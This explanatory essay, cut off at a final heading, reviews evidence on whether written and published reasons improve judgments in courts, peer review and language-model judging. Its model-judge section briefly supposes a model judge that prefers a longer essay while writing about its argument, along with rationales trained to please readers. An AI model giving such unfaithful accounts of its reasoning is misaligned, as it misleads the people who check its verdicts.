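# Do written and published reasons make expert judgments better? Evidence from courts, peer review and language-model judges

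## What are written and published reasons supposed to do for a judgment?

Reason-giving is a requirement that whoever judges a case or a piece of work write down the grounds for the verdict. In court, a judge issues an opinion (English lawyers call it a judgment) that sets out the facts, the law and how they lead to the result. In peer review, the editor of a scientific journal sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who recommend accepting or rejecting it and explain why in a report. Some institutions also publish the reasons, with or without the author's name, so that people outside the case can read them. However, many judicial decisions come with brief reasons or none (Katz and Zamir, 2025, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*).

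Part of the case for giving reasons is that nobody has the right answers to check judgments against. A weather forecaster learns by the next morning whether it rained, but a judge who wrongly disbelieves a witness may never find out. The usual incentives to be careful are often missing too. US federal judges don't face elections, their pay doesn't depend on how well they judge, and in practice nobody can fire them. The legal scholar Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, calls reasons "a currency of accountability" for such officials.

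*Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, a dispute over a flat in Manchester, shows the problem that missing reasons create. The buyers had relied on a valuation by a firm whose surveyor noted no undue hazards from settlement or landslip. When they tried to sell, the purchaser's lender hired the same firm, and a different surveyor reported structural movement. The purchaser withdrew, and the owners sued the firm for negligence. *Professional judge's duty to give reasons* (O'Hanlon, 1999) reports that the trial turned on whether the property was already subsiding at the time of the first survey. Each side called a valuer and an engineer, and the two sides' experts disagreed. According to a column in the trade magazine Building, the judge took six weeks and wrote 29 pages, most of them careful. He preferred the firm's experts but did not explain why, beyond a remark about how the experts had reacted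 to questioning, and in February 1999 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

A manuscript might report that a tutoring programme improves children's reading. If a reviewer recommends rejection and writes only that the evidence is unconvincing, the editor is in roughly the same position as the Court of Appeal in *Flannery*. If the reviewer writes instead that the tutored children read better before the programme began, the editor can check this against the starting scores.

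### Being right and being open to inspection

The verdict in *Flannery* may have been correct. The case note *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000) records that the evidence allowed the judge to reach it, but the Court of Appeal still set it aside. The case involves two different qualities, accuracy and inspectability. Accuracy is how often verdicts match a reference, such as known answers, expert labels or the applicable law. Inspectability is how well a reader can tell from the stated reasons what decided the verdict, and find errors in it.

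Written reasons can make a reviewer more accurate without helping anyone else check the verdicts, and the reverse is also possible, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 manuscripts whose merits later become clear, and sends the editor only the verdicts, 70 of them right. The journal then asks the reviewer to draft private notes before deciding, and the extra thought raises the score to 80, but the editor still sees only the verdicts. Now suppose instead that the reviewer decides as before but adds an honest account of what settled each case. The reviewer is still right 70 times, but the editor notices from the accounts that 12 of the 30 wrong verdicts rest on a misread table, and corrects them. The journal ends up with 82 correct decisions, although the reviewer has not improved. That gain depends on the editor reading the accounts and spotting the errors.

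Lawyers have long distinguished a good decision from a good explanation. Weinberg (2014), in *Adequate, Sufficient and Excessive Reasons*, retells a story about Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English judge, who supposedly advised a businessman newly appointed to the bench to give judgments, which would probably be right, but never reasons, which would almost certainly be wrong. The Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the US federal courts, takes the opposite view in its manual on opinion writing, which says that a correct decision is not enough because the judge must also satisfy readers that it is sound.

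### Four routes from reasons to better judgment

Weinberg, an appeal judge in the Australian state of Victoria, lists the benefits of giving reasons that another Australian judge, Michael Kirby, claimed in a 1984 case. One of them, winning public support for government, concerns how people receive a decision. The others could plausibly improve decisions in four ways.

The effect of writing that judges talk about most is that it makes them think again. They say an opinion "won't write" when it can't be made to work in drafting. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*, Patricia Wald (1995) drew on her years as a federal appeals judge in Washington to argue that judges may agree on a result after hearing argument, but the real test comes when one of them has to reason it out on paper, and sometimes the rationale or even the result changes midway. In 2012 Richard Posner, an appeals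 judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, cancelled a trial and sketched his tentative view, but put off entering judgment until he had written the full opinion. "I may change my mind", he explained in the order, which is reproduced in *Only Judge Posner Could Get Away With Order Like This* (Blackman, 2012).

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, argues that a formal task such as writing out reasons pushes a judge from fast, intuitive thinking towards slow, deliberate thinking. The argument applies psychology to the legal theorist Lon Fuller's idea that formalities in contract law act as a check on hasty promises. Posner, quoted by Oldfather (2008) in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, explains that reasoning can seem sound in the head and half-baked on the page, partly because the writer starts to wonder how an audience would react.

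This evidence is mostly judges' testimony about their own minds, so it deserves some caution. Oldfather also raises the possibility that writing sometimes does harm, because a judge who has written down one line of analysis may stop seeing the alternatives. Psychologists call it "verbal overshadowing" when putting a judgment into words makes it worse. Oldfather thinks the risk is greatest when a decision depends on many facts and on impressions that are hard to articulate. He notes that English judges have for centuries given their reasons largely aloud and impromptu, so judging does not inherently require a written opinion.

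Reasons also let other people check a judgment. In *Flannery*, the Court of Appeal stressed that a losing party who does not know why it lost cannot tell whether the judge made a mistake, and so cannot tell whether to appeal. Three years later, in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*, the same court said that a judge need not answer every argument or list every factor, but must identify the issues that were vital to the conclusion and explain how he or she resolved them. Where experts conflict, it may be enough to say that one account fitted the other facts better, or that one expert was plainly more objective. Hill (2026) sets out the passages in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*. Long reasons can still be inadequate. Weinberg cites an Australian tribunal whose 178-page report did not, in the reviewing court's view, disclose its reasoning.

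How much a judge must write depends partly on whether the factual findings can be appealed. In another case that Weinberg discusses, *Ta v Thompson*, police found a tenth of a gram of heroin in a man's wardrobe. He blamed guests at a New Year's party. The judge said little more than that she did not accept his evidence. Two of three appeal judges thought this was enough, in part because the law allowed no further appeal on the facts. The third dissented strongly. The majority also had some sympathy for the view that a judge who has watched a witness may have nothing to add beyond "I did not believe him". If so, readers cannot check the grounds for some verdicts, even when the judge is willing to explain them.

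Reputation is a third way that reasons can improve judgments, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer who can overturn the decision. Wald mentions the pleasure of being quoted and reprinted in law school casebooks, and the help this gives in attracting the best law clerks. She worried about unpublished opinions, which for the most part only the parties and their lawyers read. The federal appeals courts issued 20,114 of them in the year to September 1994, compared with 7,019 published ones. Wald had seen judges strike compromises in unpublished decisions to avoid a public debate about the law, and would-be dissenters go along with results they disliked so long as these set no precedent. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which people who must defend a choice in public drift towards choices they can defend, whatever they privately wanted. Stiglitz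 cites this among the arguments for public reasons. But concern for reputation may not always improve judgments. A young researcher who signs a review of a senior colleague's paper has a reputation to protect, but also a reason to be lenient.

Finally, other people can learn from the record. Wald observed that more than eight hundred federal judges interpret the same American statutes, and they can hardly do so consistently unless they can read why earlier cases came out as they did. The same might hold for journals, where new reviewers could read reports on other papers to learn what a serious objection looks like. Learning from the record improves later judgments but not the one being explained. Wald also noticed that it distorts the law, which comes to consist of the cases that judges chose to write up.

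### The realist objection

Most of these purposes assume that the reasons influenced the verdict. The legal realists, a movement of American lawyers and judges in the early twentieth century, doubted this. They thought a judge first reaches a result by intuition, sympathy or politics, and then finds reasons to support it.

Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, compared himself in *The Judgment Intuitive* with Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who reads all the papers with great care and then decides by throwing dice. Hutcheson said he did much the same in hard cases, except that he waited for a hunch instead of throwing dice. He wrote the opinion afterwards, as an "apologia" for the decision. He described a patent trial in which one lawyer saw an invention of the highest order and the other a mere mechanical improvement. Hutcheson read everything, waited until he had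 a hunch that there was an invention, and wrote an opinion so persuasive that both sides accepted the result.

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Post-hoc rationalisation means composing reasons to defend a verdict reached on other grounds. Hutcheson cheerfully admitted to rationalising in this way, and he did not think his verdicts were any worse for it. He thought hunches, after long study of the evidence, gave the best chance of justice. His version of the objection is therefore about inspectability rather than accuracy. A reader of the patent opinion could check every step and still learn little about why he ruled as he did. Stiglitz describes a stronger version, in which reasons are so flexible, and self-deception so easy, that having to supply them hardly constrains anyone.

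Judges' stories about opinions that "won't write" are the natural reply. If judges sometimes fail to justify a result in writing, then they cannot justify just anything, and a verdict that survives drafting has passed a kind of test, even if it began as a hunch. Written reasons may therefore filter verdicts without causing them. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this filter is and how often stated reasons match real ones.

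Appeal judges also decide in panels, and Wald describes opinion writers dropping the rationale they prefer for one that a majority will sign. A published opinion may therefore not give the reasons that moved even its own author. Schwartzman (2008) asks whether judges have a duty to be sincere, that is, to believe the reasons they give. Sincerity differs from faithfulness, because a judge can believe every sentence of an opinion and still be wrong about what swayed the decision.

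### Three choices that people run together

An institution that wants reasons has three things to decide, and it can decide them separately.

Institutions can choose whether to require reasons at all. Oldfather quotes a rule that lets the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decide some appeals with only the word "affirmed" and a citation of the rule.

It also matters whether the reasons come before or after the verdict. Posner wrote his reasons before entering judgment. But the *Flannery* court suggested that when a losing party complains of missing reasons, the trial judge should have the chance to supply them in a sworn statement. That may help an appeal court, but it comes too late to make the judge think again before deciding, and it encourages the judge to rationalise the verdict.

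The remaining choice is who sees the reasons (nobody, the parties, a reviewing court or editor, or the public) and whether they carry the author's name. Liu tests order and publicity in separate experiments. When a journal starts publishing reports it already collects, only the audience changes, so the results provide little evidence about whether writing a report helps the reviewer.

### Model judges

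A model judge is a language model used to score, compare or grade work. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The user gives the judge a prompt containing the work, some criteria and an instruction. In pointwise judging the model scores one piece of work alone, and in pairwise judging it picks the better of two. Its rationale is the explanation it gives for the verdict. Each piece of text the model generates depends on everything before it, so a rationale written before the verdict is part of the input that produces the verdict, while one written afterwards cannot have influenced it. Chain-of-thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because its developers trained it to.

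A rationale written before the verdict can still be unfaithful. A model judge might prefer one of two essays because it is longer, yet write about the quality of its argument. Some of the routes also apply less well to models. A person can check a model's rationale much as an editor checks a reviewer's report, and developers can learn from a collection of rationales. Reputation has no obvious counterpart, because a model has no career to protect. Its developers could train it on how readers rate its explanations, but that would reward rationales that readers like, which may not be the faithful ones.

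## Do judges decide better when they must write their reasons first?

The belief that writing helps judges decide well long rested on judges' own accounts. In 2016 Liu tested it on serving judges in Zhejiang, China, who were attending short courses at the Judges College in Hangzhou. Liu invited them to decide short written cases in class. Some of the judges, chosen at random, had to write down their reasons before they could open the page for the verdict. Because the choice was random, a large difference between the groups should come from the procedure rather than from differences between the judges.

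### The motorcyclist and the lawyer

In one case, a man was rushing his wife to hospital to give birth when his motorcycle hit a lawyer from an international firm, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The rider accepted that the accident was his fault. The lawyer earned 230,000 US dollars a year and claimed 229,369 yuan for lost income. The rider earned 6,200 yuan a month, had a mortgage, a new baby and two parents to support, and asked the court to reduce the sum. On Liu's reading, Chinese tort law required him to pay all of it, so the judges had to choose between the law and their sympathy.

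All the judges in this experiment gave a verdict and wrote reasons, but one group wrote their reasons before deciding and the other wrote them afterward. Of the 37 who wrote first, 24 (about 65%) ordered the rider to pay in full, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first (about 32%). The average award was 183,490 yuan among those who wrote first and 138,402 among those who decided first, or roughly 80% and 60% of the claim. If the order made no difference, a gap in verdicts at least this wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

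Judges who wrote their reasons first also reported less confidence, averaging 56% against 69% among those who decided first. Liu suspects post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that judges who had already decided convinced themselves of the verdict by writing reasons for it. If that is right, writing reasons afterwards may do some harm, because it makes judges more confident in a decision without testing it.

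However, the two groups had different writing tasks. Liu asked the judges who wrote first for the legal basis of the plaintiff's claim and then of the defendant's. The judges who decided first got an empty box for their reasoning. The judges who wrote first therefore had to set out the law on both sides, while the others could defend the side they had picked, so part of the gap may come from the difference in tasks rather than the timing.

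Another of Liu's experiments gives this suspicion some support. Judges had to decide whether a man could leave his savings to his mistress. Before deciding, some of them had to explain an intricate doctrine of German property law unrelated to the case. Of those judges, 27 of 40 upheld the will in full, compared with 17 of the 37 who were not given this task, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). If an irrelevant legal quiz can push judges towards the formal rule, two questions about "legal basis" might do so as well, wherever they come in the sequence.

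It is also hard to know whether the judges who wrote their reasons first had already decided. Burd and Hans (2018), in *Reasoned Verdicts*, point out that jurors who must answer questions of fact and give reasons may settle on guilt first and then work backwards. A judge reading about the motorcyclist could do the same. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of the forms on which juries return verdicts, describes an experiment by Carlson and Russo in which mock jurors interpreted new evidence to fit their existing beliefs, even after a warning not to. If anything, this makes Liu's result more interesting, because many of the judges who wrote first presumably leaned towards the rider as they read, yet writing still seems to have changed some of their minds.

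### The stolen bribe

In the motorcyclist case, people can disagree about which award was right. Liu avoided this difficulty in the next experiments by looking for bias, meaning a difference between sentences that the law cannot justify. In September 2016 a group of 145 judges at the college read about a Ms Long. Early one morning two men smashed her car windows, grabbed a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled with an accomplice on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to choose between legitimate self-defence, which means acquittal, and excessive self-defence, which amounts to manslaughter, and then pass sentence. Some of them also read details that have no bearing on self-defence, namely that Ms Long was a government official, that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that the bribery would be tried separately.

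Liu let some judges go straight to the verdict. Others first had to write down which legal and factual reasons might justify each of the two verdicts. A third group wrote nothing but had to wait one minute before going on. Liu added the pause to test whether writing works by making judges think. If so, a minute for thinking should have much the same effect.

If writing reduced the bribe's effect only by making judges pay less attention to everything, their decisions would be no better. Liu therefore had the judges sentence a second defendant, Mr Dou, a waiter whose wages were three months late and who stole 23,172 yuan from sleeping colleagues. In one version he had recently served ten months for theft, which should increase his sentence because Chinese law requires judges to punish repeat offenders more heavily.

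Average prison sentences in years:

| Procedure | Ms Long, bribe mentioned | Ms Long, no bribe | Mr Dou, earlier conviction | Mr Dou, no conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 4.25 | 3.20 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 4.32 | 3.32 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 4.17 | 3.33 |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to Ms Long's sentence when judges decided at once, and about a third of a year when they wrote or waited first. Mr Dou's record added between 0.85 and 1.05 years whatever the procedure. Judges who decided Ms Long's case at once took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote took 322. As in the motorcyclist case, the groups that thought longer were less confident, with confidence at 72% for immediate decisions, 66% after the pause and 64% after writing.

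The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Liu had between 20 and 27 judges in each of the six groups for Ms Long's case. The effect of the bribe is clear among judges who decided at once, but the claim that writing helps depends on whether writing reduced that effect. That reduction is a difference between two differences, which is hard to measure with so few people. Writing reduced the effect by 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53, which is significant only at the loose 10% level. Waiting reduced it by almost the same amount, but that result just missed significance even at 10%.

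Liu's finding applies mainly to the prison sentences judges gave Ms Long, and much less to their verdicts. Judges who decided at once convicted her 71% of the time if they knew about the bribe and 56% if they did not. Among judges who paused first, the figures were 62% and 48%, so waiting left the gap almost as wide. Among those who wrote their reasons first, they were 57% and 60%. None of these gaps is statistically significant.

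In Mr Dou's case, Liu asked the judges who wrote first why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate, and did not ask them to argue both sides. That question invites judges to defend a view they have already formed. Their confidence was 76%, against 70% among judges who decided at once. Liu thinks confidence did not drop because intuition and law did not conflict in this case, but the wording of the question might explain it equally well.

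Even on the most favourable reading, writing reduced the effect of the bribe but did not remove it. Judges can also write fluent reasons for biased results, as Liu and Li (2019) found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, a study of how Chinese judges justify decisions swayed by improper influences.

If a minute's pause improves sentences as much as writing a page of reasons, a court that cares only about accuracy could stop requiring written reasons. But a pause leaves nothing for the losing party or an appeal court to read. Liu makes roughly the opposite proposal for juries, that jurors should write down their reasons before they discuss the case and nobody should ever reveal them. That would keep the benefit to the jurors' thinking, but nobody else could inspect their reasons.

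*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of the research, adds a study of judges who delegate the writing, as American judges do when their law clerks draft opinions. Delegation reinforced the bias. One plausible explanation is that only the person drafting an opinion finds out that it "won't write". A judge who decides the verdict and receives a finished justification never runs into that difficulty, and may also feel that justifying the result is someone else's job. Whatever the cause, written reasons don't guarantee that the judge had to think them through.

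### Unfair rules and the pull of precedent

Most experiments on judicial reasons concern biases. Katz and Zamir instead studied what they call hard cases, where a formal legal rule gives a result that seems unjust. Having to give reasons could hold judges to the rule, since it is usually the easiest thing to cite, but it could also give them space to explain why a case deserves an exception.

Katz and Zamir ran four experiments on the question and pre-registered them, recording their plans in advance so that it would be harder to search afterwards for a comparison that happened to work. They also tested whether one decision affects the next, and whether requiring judges to give reasons changes that effect. For example, if a court excuses a tenant who paid the rent late because she was unconscious in hospital, a judge might become more likely to excuse a tenant who simply forgot. If exceptions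 spread in this way, a kind decision in one case does harm in others, and reasons might limit that harm by spelling out what was special about the first case. Katz and Zamir also tested the reverse, in which a court applies the rule in an easy case and a later judge faces a hard one.

Giving reasons does seem to change what people decide in such cases. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared laypeople, lawyers and judges with three language models in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans". This doesn't show whether giving reasons moves people towards the rule or away from it. The best evidence on direction is still Liu's motorcyclist experiment, in which the judges who wrote first moved towards the rule. But both groups gave reasons, and only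 one had to go through the law on each side.

Katz (2025) tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, and found that sympathy for a litigant swayed them less when they were instructed to follow the plain meaning of the law instead of the legislature's intention or the policy behind it. A short instruction about how to read a statute may therefore produce some of the effect that Liu attributes to writing.

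### When explaining a choice makes it worse

Psychologists have found that explaining a choice can make it worse. In the best-known experiment, by Wilson and Schooler (1991), students tasted and rated several strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts than those who simply tasted and rated them. Wilson and colleagues later reported that people who examined their reasons could be less satisfied with what they chose. Liu cites both papers, along with McMackin and Slovic (2000), who found that justifying their answers made people perform worse on an aesthetic task.

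Other experiments suggest the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman described two programmes against a deadly disease, either by how many people each would save or by how many would die. People were much more willing to choose the riskier one when they read about deaths, although the numbers were the same. This is called a framing effect. Sieck and Yates (1997) found that framing had less influence on people who wrote out their thinking. In another study that Liu cites, by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000), car experts estimating a price were less influenced by an initial figure if they had talked through reasons against it. Both groups of researchers thought the exercise brought to mind relevant information that the frame or the first figure had led people to overlook.

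The largest test found smaller effects. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, surveyed thousands of American adults and had some of them explain their attitude in a few sentences before choosing. In a version of the disease problem with 1,975 people, the wording shifted choices by 28.3 percentage points. Writing reasons reduced this shift by only 4.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In an experiment with 4,679 people, support for a highway bill was 29.7 points higher when the respondent's own party backed it, and writing reasons had almost no effect. Working through the costs and benefits in figures cut the partisan gap to 18.8 points.

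Writing reasons worked better on a third problem. People who did not have to write first supported a crop insurance scheme about equally whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Among those who did, support was about 10 points higher for the scheme that created 2,500 jobs, a result that was borderline statistically significant.

Chen and Libgober draw on Lerner and Tetlock's review of research on accountability, which means having to answer to somebody for a decision. According to the review, extra care before a decision reduces a bias only if it brings to mind a new way of solving the problem. Accountability can make a bias worse when one option is easier to justify than the other. This helps explain the mixed results. A loyal Democrat or Republican asked to explain support for a highway bill can easily write about highways without mentioning the party. Someone writing about crop insurance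 may notice that 2,500 is a large number. Liu's judges had to write down the arguments for each side, so they could hardly avoid noticing some they had first overlooked.

The jam result makes sense in the same way, because explaining a choice shifts weight towards whatever is easy to put into words, and the taste of jam is hard to describe. The law is already in words, so writing reasons should generally lead a judge to give more weight to things that ought to count. A judge also can't write a legitimate reason why a bribe makes a car chase more culpable.

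Liu concludes that the jam problem has little to do with judges, because judging is an analytical task. This seems too quick, because Liu's judges read a page of facts and did not have to decide whether any witness was lying, which is often the main question in ordinary trials. The appeal judges in *Ta v Thompson* doubted that a judge who watched a witness and disbelieved them could always explain why, and the jam experiment suggests that forcing an explanation might sometimes distort the judge's impression. None of these studies tested this on judges.

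Jury research suggests a related risk in asking for reasons point by point. Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors decided more in line with the evidence, and with more confidence, when they heard it as a chronological story than when it was sorted by legal issue. Burd and Hans note that a form asking for answers and reasons point by point resembles sorting by legal issue. Spanish juries fill in such a form, voting on a list of factual questions and giving brief reasons for each answer.

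The form of the verdict can change who wins. In the first experiment in *Diverging Decisions?*, 267 mock jurors read about a defamation claim. Those who returned an overall verdict found for the plaintiff more often than those who answered only a set of factual questions. In the second, 292 mock jurors deliberated in groups, and overall verdicts again favoured the plaintiff more than a form that combined factual questions with reasons. Because that form added both questions and reasons, the difference can't be attributed to the reasons alone.

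### Is following the law the same as deciding better?

If accuracy means matching the applicable law, the judges who wrote first in the motorcyclist case were more accurate, provided Liu has the law right. Liu says that tort law required full payment but also calls the case a close one. About two thirds of the judges in the study sat in civil courts, and most of those who decided first thought they could reduce the award. Sympathy may have swayed them, or they may have known of some flexibility in practice that a summary of the rule leaves out.

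In some of Liu's other experiments, the "deliberate" answer depends even more on the researcher's point of view. In one case, kidnappers held a businessman and his nephew and forced the businessman to help strangle another captive. Liu predicted that a judge who thought coolly would be lenient because the killing saved two lives, although Chinese law on the point is unsettled. When the argument for acquittal came with its technical legal name, 24 of 43 judges acquitted him, compared with 12 of 39 who read it in plain language. Anyone who considers the killing a murder could read the same figures as evidence that jargon makes judges worse. So "more deliberate" meant harsher on a poor motorcyclist and more lenient toward a man who had killed under threat, and it is hard to give one account of good judging that obviously covers both.

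Experiments with language models bear on the old question of whether judges should always follow a rule, even to an unfair result. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model, while the judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed. In Katz and Zamir's comparison, models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice. These models would be better judges than the humans if strictness were all that mattered, but Katz and Zamir call them rigid.

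The case of Ms Long gives firmer evidence of improvement, because the bribe should not affect her sentence, whatever the correct sentence is. But it tests only consistency. The judges who wrote first gave her similar sentences whether or not they knew about the bribe, and both sentences could be too short or too long. Mr Dou's case makes the result more convincing, since it suggests that judges who wrote first could still respond to a legally relevant fact.

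### What a classroom of judges can show

A great strength of Liu's experiments is that the participants were judges. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly ones with real judges, because laypeople mostly behave very differently from judges on legal tasks. By that standard, Chen and Libgober's thousands of survey respondents and the students in jam-tasting experiments are weak evidence of how reasons affect judges.

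But real judges are hard to recruit in large numbers. The motorcyclist experiment had 81 judges and found a gap of 33 percentage points between the groups, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 points. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size. Chen and Libgober calculated that they needed nearly 2,000 people to have at least a 75% chance of detecting a 40% cut in the framing bias. Liu tested a similar question, whether writing shrinks a bias, on about 100 judges. Small studies can also miss real effects. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case in eight versions and found only weak evidence that the law influenced them. With fewer than eight judges per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate influence.

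The judges in the motorcyclist experiment were not typical either. They were on a training course in academic writing, which can help a Chinese judge win promotion. Their average age was 32, and 93% worked in local courts. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but older judges, or judges less interested in writing, might respond differently. No other team in this literature has repeated the order experiment on a new sample.

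The biggest difference between the classroom and a real court is probably time. Judges who decided Ms Long's case at once spent under three and a half minutes on it. A judge in a contested trial may spend weeks on the case, and if writing helps mainly by making people stop and think, that judge may have done most of the thinking before drafting begins. Liu accepts this but argues that judges who know a researcher is watching should be especially careful to follow the law, so the classroom may understate the bias in real courts. Both points are reasonable, and the data don't show which matters more. It seems safer to apply the findings to quick decisions, such as short hearings on a crowded list, than to long judgments. Reasons are also supposed to improve decisions by exposing them to scrutiny, but when Liu told a further group of judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously,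 this had no detectable effect on the verdicts.

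## Does a duty to give public reasons change what courts and officials decide?

One way to find out whether publishing reasons improves decisions is to compare decisions with and without published reasons. The US federal appeals courts look like a good place to try this because they produce both kinds in large numbers. *Strategic Publication* (Grunwald, 2018) reports that they published opinions in about 40% of the cases they decided on the merits in 1985 and in only 13% by 2015. Grunwald also quotes Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago: "Most judges, myself included, are not nearly as careful in dealing with unpublished decisions."

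Judges choose which opinions to publish, which makes the effect of publication hard to measure. Grunwald studied the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, where panels upheld the lower court in 84% of their unpublished decisions but only 45% of their published ones. This gap doesn't show that publication makes appeal judges stricter, because judges are supposed to publish when a case raises a new question or changes the law, and a decision to overturn a lower court is more likely to do that.

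The word "unpublished" is also misleading. Courts once gave these opinions only to the parties, but most now appear in legal databases, and lawyers have been free to cite new ones since 2007. Unlike published opinions, they do not bind later panels. Comparing published and unpublished opinions therefore provides little evidence about the effect of having readers.

### How judges decide what to publish

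Each appeals court has its own rules for publication, and most are vague. Under a typical rule, judges should publish an opinion if it clarifies a rule of law or involves an issue "of continuing public interest". Courts don't explain why they publish one opinion and not another. When a bar committee reviewed unpublished decisions from Wald's court in Washington, it questioned the choice not to publish in 40% of the cases.

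Grunwald opens with *Ricci v DeStefano*, in which white firefighters sued the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a promotion exam because of racial disparities. The parties filed more than 100 pages of argument, and the hearing lasted over an hour. The three appeal judges, including Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice, decided the case in an unpublished order of 162 words. José Cabranes, another judge on the court, happened to read about the case in a local newspaper and asked the full court to rehear it. The court refused by seven votes to six, and Cabranes wrote a fierce dissent. The Supreme Court later reversed the panel's decision. Sotomayor said that earlier rulings had already settled the legal questions. The New York Times reported that the panel had struggled to agree and had used the short order to find common ground.

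If the newspaper was right, the panel had made the kind of bargain Wald described, in which a would-be dissenter accepts a result so long as it sets no precedent. The majority gains too, because it avoids a dissent. In one study Grunwald cites, the odds that the full court would reconsider a decision were 39 times higher if it came with a dissent.

Grunwald tested whether judges give up publication in exchange for a unanimous decision, using 5,702 Third Circuit decisions from 2008 to 2013, of which 17% were published. The court appears to assign judges to panels at random, so panels of different political make-up should get similar cases. Disagreement is more likely on politically mixed panels, so if judges make this trade, those panels should publish less often.

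Percentage of decisions published, by the party of the president who appointed each judge:

| Panel | All cases | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republicans | 21.6 | 26.7 | 14.0 |
| Two Republicans, one Democrat | 15.0 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| One Republican, two Democrats | 17.5 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Three Democrats | 17.3 | 22.2 | 8.9 |

Adding a Democrat to an all-Republican panel cut the publication rate by more than six percentage points. The same pattern appeared for ten of the eleven Republican judges Grunwald could examine individually, although for some the difference was small. Adding a Republican to an all-Democratic panel made no difference. Grunwald suggests that a lone Republican had less to threaten with because Democratic appointees held most of the seats on the full court for nearly all of the period, but had no data to test this.

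A tendency among Democrats to publish less does not by itself explain this pattern, because the publication rate rises slightly when a second Democrat joins a panel instead of continuing to fall. The evidence comes from one court over six years, and two earlier studies of narrower groups of cases found no reliable link between politics and publication, but it is enough to make published opinions a doubtful guide to how judges behave. Researchers have often found that mixed panels write more moderate opinions and concluded that colleagues restrain one another. Part of that moderation may come from mixed panels leaving their most contentious decisions unpublished.

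Publication also varies with the judge who writes the opinion. Varsava, in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (2024), examined decisions from 2005 to 2017, mainly in the six appeals courts where many unpublished opinions carry a judge's name. Holding other factors constant, opinions by men were more likely to be published than opinions by women, and opinions by white judges more likely than opinions by Black judges. Opinions by graduates of the 14 top-ranked law schools were also more likely to be published, and this advantage was larger for women than for men. Later courts cited opinions by women and Black judges less often, but this gap disappeared once Varsava controlled for publication.

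These are correlations, and Varsava calls the study exploratory. Judges may undervalue some colleagues' work, or some judges may get less important opinions to write. Courts mostly assign cases to panels at random, but the presiding judge usually chooses who writes the opinion. Varsava cites a study by Tillman and Hinkle that suggests this choice matters. They found that white and male judges were more likely to write published opinions, but the difference was statistically significant only when the judge assigning the opinion was white or male.

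Published and unpublished opinions differ in their cases, panels and authors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of publication. To measure that effect, researchers need a situation in which something other than the judges' own choice determines who must give public reasons.

### A mistake that a blogger noticed

Publishing reasons can also help without changing the original decision, if readers find mistakes in them. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may not execute someone for raping a child, relying on evidence of a national consensus against the punishment. As part of that evidence, the justices wrote that Congress had extended the federal death penalty in 1994 to some crimes other than killing, but not to child rape.

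A few days later, Dwight Sullivan pointed out on a military justice blog that Congress had made child rape a capital crime in military law in 2006. The New York Times reported the following week that neither side's lawyers had known about the change. Abramowicz and Colby (2009), in *Notice-and-Comment Judicial Decisionmaking*, use the case to argue that judges should let the public comment on draft opinions.

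Sullivan could correct the justices because they had written down a specific claim about federal law. Published reasons can therefore let readers find errors that the judges, their clerks and both legal teams missed. The ruling may still have been right, since one military law may count for little against the rest of the evidence.

Nobody had arranged this check, though, and it came after the ruling. The lawyers had written their arguments before they knew how the justices would reason, so they could not respond to the sentence containing the error. Abramowicz and Colby describe a less famous mistake in a 1992 case about how many seats each state should have in the House of Representatives. The justices misunderstood an expert's statement and used a meaningless denominator in a calculation. Paul Edelman explained the mistake in a law journal 14 years later.

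Some courts in California and Arizona already show the parties a draft before the hearing. Abramowicz and Colby would open drafts to public comment, with strict limits on the length of comments and penalties for lawyers who repeat others' points. They admit that it is hard to judge rigorously whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. They argue partly that commenters would catch errors, as Sullivan did, and partly that judges who expect criticism will consider counterarguments in advance.

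### Telling judges that students will read their decisions

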